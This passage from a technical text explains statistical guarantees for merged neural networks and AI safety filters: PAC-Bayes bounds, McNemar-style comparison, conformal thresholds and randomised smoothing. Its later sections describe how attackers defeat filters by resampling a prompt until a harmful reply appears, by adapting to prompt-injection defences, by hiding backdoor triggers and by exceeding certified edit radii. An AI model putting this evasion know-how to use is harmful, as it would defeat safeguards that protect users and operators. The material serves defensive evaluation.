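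In this formula, the bound depends on the number of coefficients but not on the size of the network. Kim and colleagues use normal distributions with a variance of 0.05 for each coefficient, so the divergence is ten times the squared distance between the centres of P and Q. Moving one coefficient by 0.3 adds 0.9 to the divergence. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is then 21 percentage points above the measured error. It is 26 points above if seven coefficients each move by 0.3, and 96 points above if 196 do.

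In their main experiments, they used eight fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model with about 88 million parameters. They left out the version trained for the target task, merged the other seven, and chose the coefficients using 100 labelled examples of the target task. The table gives results for handwritten digits, using a tighter version of the bound. AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each parent or for each layer of each parent.

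| Merging method | Coefficients learned | Error on test data | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 1 | 24.6% | 48.6% |
| TIES | 1 | 19.0% | 42.8% |
| AdaMerging, per parent | 7 | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| AdaMerging, per layer | 196 | 11.3% | 100% (vacuous) |
| Per layer, minimising the bound | 196 | 34.3% | 53.2% |
| Per layer, minimising the bound, half the data used to choose P | 196 | 11.7% | 30.9% |

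The last row works because P is already close to a good merge, so Q can stay close to P. Using half the examples to choose P doesn't invalidate the bound, which uses only the other half.

Kim and colleagues also merged the language model Mistral-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it, again with 100 examples per task. On the 15 reasoning tasks they count as successful merges, the guaranteed limit on the error ranged from 35.7% to 91.8%. On ten of the other twelve tasks, it was vacuous. Some of the non-vacuous limits are still weak. The limit for a yes-or-no task about following directions was 58.4%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

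The bound holds only if the examples are independent draws from the source of the future data and P does not depend on them. It covers a randomised model that draws new coefficients from Q for every prediction, which would be impractical for a large model in service. For a single fixed merge, the developer can instead list M candidate merges before seeing the data. The divergence is then ln M, and the number of tests needed under the Bonferroni correction also grows with ln M. With 100 candidates and 100 examples, the allowance is about 25 percentage points, compared with 20 for a single candidate.

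More data narrows the allowance. With a few thousand examples, Kim and colleagues could guarantee an error within five percentage points of the training error on all five image tasks. But even a tight bound limits only the average error on ordinary data, so all the mistakes could still fall on one rare kind of input.

### Comparing parent and merged model on the same inputs

Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether the merge made a model worse. Running parent and merged model on the same inputs can detect much smaller losses than comparing two separate scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every input on which the models agree. Suppose a developer runs a parent filter and a merged filter on 10,000 labelled requests:

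| | Merged model correct | Merged model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent correct | 9,600 | 100 |
| Parent wrong | 60 | 240 |

The parent is right 97.0% of the time and the merged model 96.6%. Of the 160 disagreements, 100 favour the parent. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of at least 100 favouring the parent would be only about 0.1%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. If the developer had treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the probability would have been about 5%, and the developer might have dismissed the drop as noise.

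Kübler and colleagues tested the method on compressed language models, using benchmarks with up to 25,282 questions. It detected a 0.3 percentage point drop in accuracy in a model with 70 billion parameters. Rounding changed whether 1.3% to 2.8% of an unchanged model's answers were correct when it was run again or on different hardware, but the test raised no false alarms. One compressed model's results changed on 8.7% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, and the test rightly found no evidence of a decline. The study did not include merged models, but the calculation doesn't depend on how the second model was made.

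This test isn't enough for a security team, because new successes can cancel out new failures. If a merged filter catches 100 attacks that the parent missed and misses 100 that the parent caught, the test detects no problem. The 100 newly missed attacks might all use one technique, which an attacker can repeat, so someone should read them. The team can also apply the formula for clean test runs to new failures alone. If 2,995 random requests produce no case where the parent is right and the merged model is wrong, then with 95% confidence the merge broke fewer than 1 request in 1,000.

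Pooling the results of many tasks can hide the loss of a skill that the merge destroyed, like the harm ratings in the Gemma experiment described earlier. Kübler and colleagues therefore look for the task with the most significant drop and simulate how large such a drop would be by chance. They also suggest saving computation by removing questions whose results rarely change. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, this nearly halved the number of questions and kept 1,662 of the 1,864 changes that one form of compression caused. Removing questions is riskier for merges, which usually alter a model more than compression does. An attack that the parent blocks every time would be among the first questions removed, even though the merged model must also block it.

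### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a developer runs a merged malware detector on 999 randomly chosen malicious programs and sorts the scores. If the next malicious program comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10/1,000 chance of falling below the tenth-lowest of the 999 scores. Setting the alarm threshold at that score limits the chance of missing that program to 1%, regardless of how the network computes its scores.

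The 1% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 999 programs the developer might have drawn. For about one set in twenty, the true miss rate is above roughly 1.6%. Merging changes the scores, so the old threshold is no longer valid, but recalibrating takes only 999 runs of the merged model.

The verifier NNV uses the same idea. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it includes a conformal method that scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

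### When an attacker chooses the input

All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, but an attacker can look for one failing input and send it every time. Even if 3 million clean tests have shown that a chatbot fails on fewer than one prompt in a million, there may be many failing prompts to find. One in a million of the 6 × 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts (see the previous section) is about 6 × 10⁴⁵ prompts. Random tests are also unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger, so they can't replace a scanner.

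Testing with known attacks is more informative, but the bound then covers only attacks drawn from the same collection. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that many defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, become less effective when attackers adapt to them.

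An attacker can also exploit the randomness of a model's replies. If a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in 1,000, the same calculation a tester uses shows that sending it 2,995 times gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful reply.

For a fixed prompt, sampling gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the guided search by Nazeri and colleagues, described in the previous section, gives a proven lower bound. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling gave upper bounds from 0.038 to 0.284 at 95% confidence, because 1,000 tokens allow only about 95 short replies or 11 long ones. At one setting of Llama 3.2, the two methods put the true probability between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.049. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million by sampling would take about 3.7 million replies to the same prompt, all of them harmless.

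Bounds for single prompts can also support a claim about a whole distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on a random sample from a distribution of adversarial system prompts and showed with 95% confidence that, for every model and task they tested, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against an attacker who can make any small change to a particular input. It treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks of any size. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common result.

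Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the classifier flags a share p of the noisy copies of x. For every x′ within a distance δ of x, it flags at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

of the copies of x′, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The reason is that the two clouds of noisy copies overlap. If δ is small compared with σ, a copy of x′ could almost as easily have come from x, so no classifier can treat the two clouds very differently.

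If the system blocks an input whenever the classifier flags more than a share τ of its copies, an attacker can't get x unblocked by moving it less than

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With p = 0.99 and a majority vote (τ = 0.5), the radius r is 2.33σ. Delattre and colleagues use a much lower τ to certify "unsafe" verdicts. Lowering τ to 0.1 extends the radius to 3.61σ, but the system then also blocks harmless inputs whenever the classifier flags more than a tenth of their noisy copies.

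Because p is not known exactly, the developer has to estimate it from a finite number of runs and use a lower confidence bound in its place. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the radius as depending on the number of samples. Even if the classifier flags every copy, the radius for a majority vote at 99.9% confidence is 1.50σ after 100 runs, 2.46σ after 1,000 and 3.20σ after 10,000. Running a small filter that many times may be practical, but running one with billions of parameters that often takes a lot of compute. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, as *Position* (2025) describes, so a service that runs its filter once per request, without the vote, has no guarantee.

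### Smoothing a text filter

Gaussian noise suits images because pixels are numbers, but adding a number to a word is meaningless. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a basic obstacle to applying the standard theory to language. Researchers have therefore replaced the noise with random edits. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and substitutes similar ones. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of the input, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extends that method to text classifiers with more than two classes.

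Deletion is simple enough to analyse by hand. Suppose the filter deletes each token with probability q before it classifies what remains, and it flags a share p of the shortened copies. An attacker then inserts, deletes or replaces r tokens. With probability qʳ, the random deletions remove every token that differs between the two texts, and the same shortened copy remains in both cases. The share of flagged copies can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ, to

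p − 1 + qʳ.

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, this is 0.52 for six edits and 0.47 for seven, so a majority vote would withstand any six edits. But the classifier receives on average only ten of every hundred tokens and still has to recognise a forbidden request from them.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) make the deletion rate depend on the length of the text in *AdaptDel*, because a long text usually remains recognisable after heavier deletion. They report that this increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That may correspond to only about five more edits, because there are ten million ways to replace one token in a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000.

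A radius of six edits covers misspellings and a few inserted words, but not a paraphrase, a translation or a long role-play story wrapped around the request. If an attacker appends 20 tokens, then by the formula above a majority vote can withstand this only if q is above 0.966, which leaves the classifier with about three tokens in every hundred. A small number of edits can also change the meaning of a text. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, so if a filter flags the second question with a certified radius of at least one edit, it must also flag the harmless first one.

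Delattre and colleagues show that certifying a filter's text and image inputs separately does not cover changes to both, because changes within each limit can together reverse the filter's verdict. Their joint method certifies that the filter keeps calling a text-image pair unsafe under any changes to a given number of tokens and any change to the image up to a given distance. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* covers only changes to the image, but it handles free-text answers by using another model to group those with the same meaning, so that they can be counted as votes.

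The smoothing formulas hold for any classifier, so they still apply after a merge, but the developer has to collect new votes because the old ones came from different weights. The new votes may be closer, because a filter usually needs training to classify text with nine tenths of its tokens missing, and merging it with a parent that never had that training could weaken this ability. The developer can check by computing the certified radius for the same texts before and after the merge.
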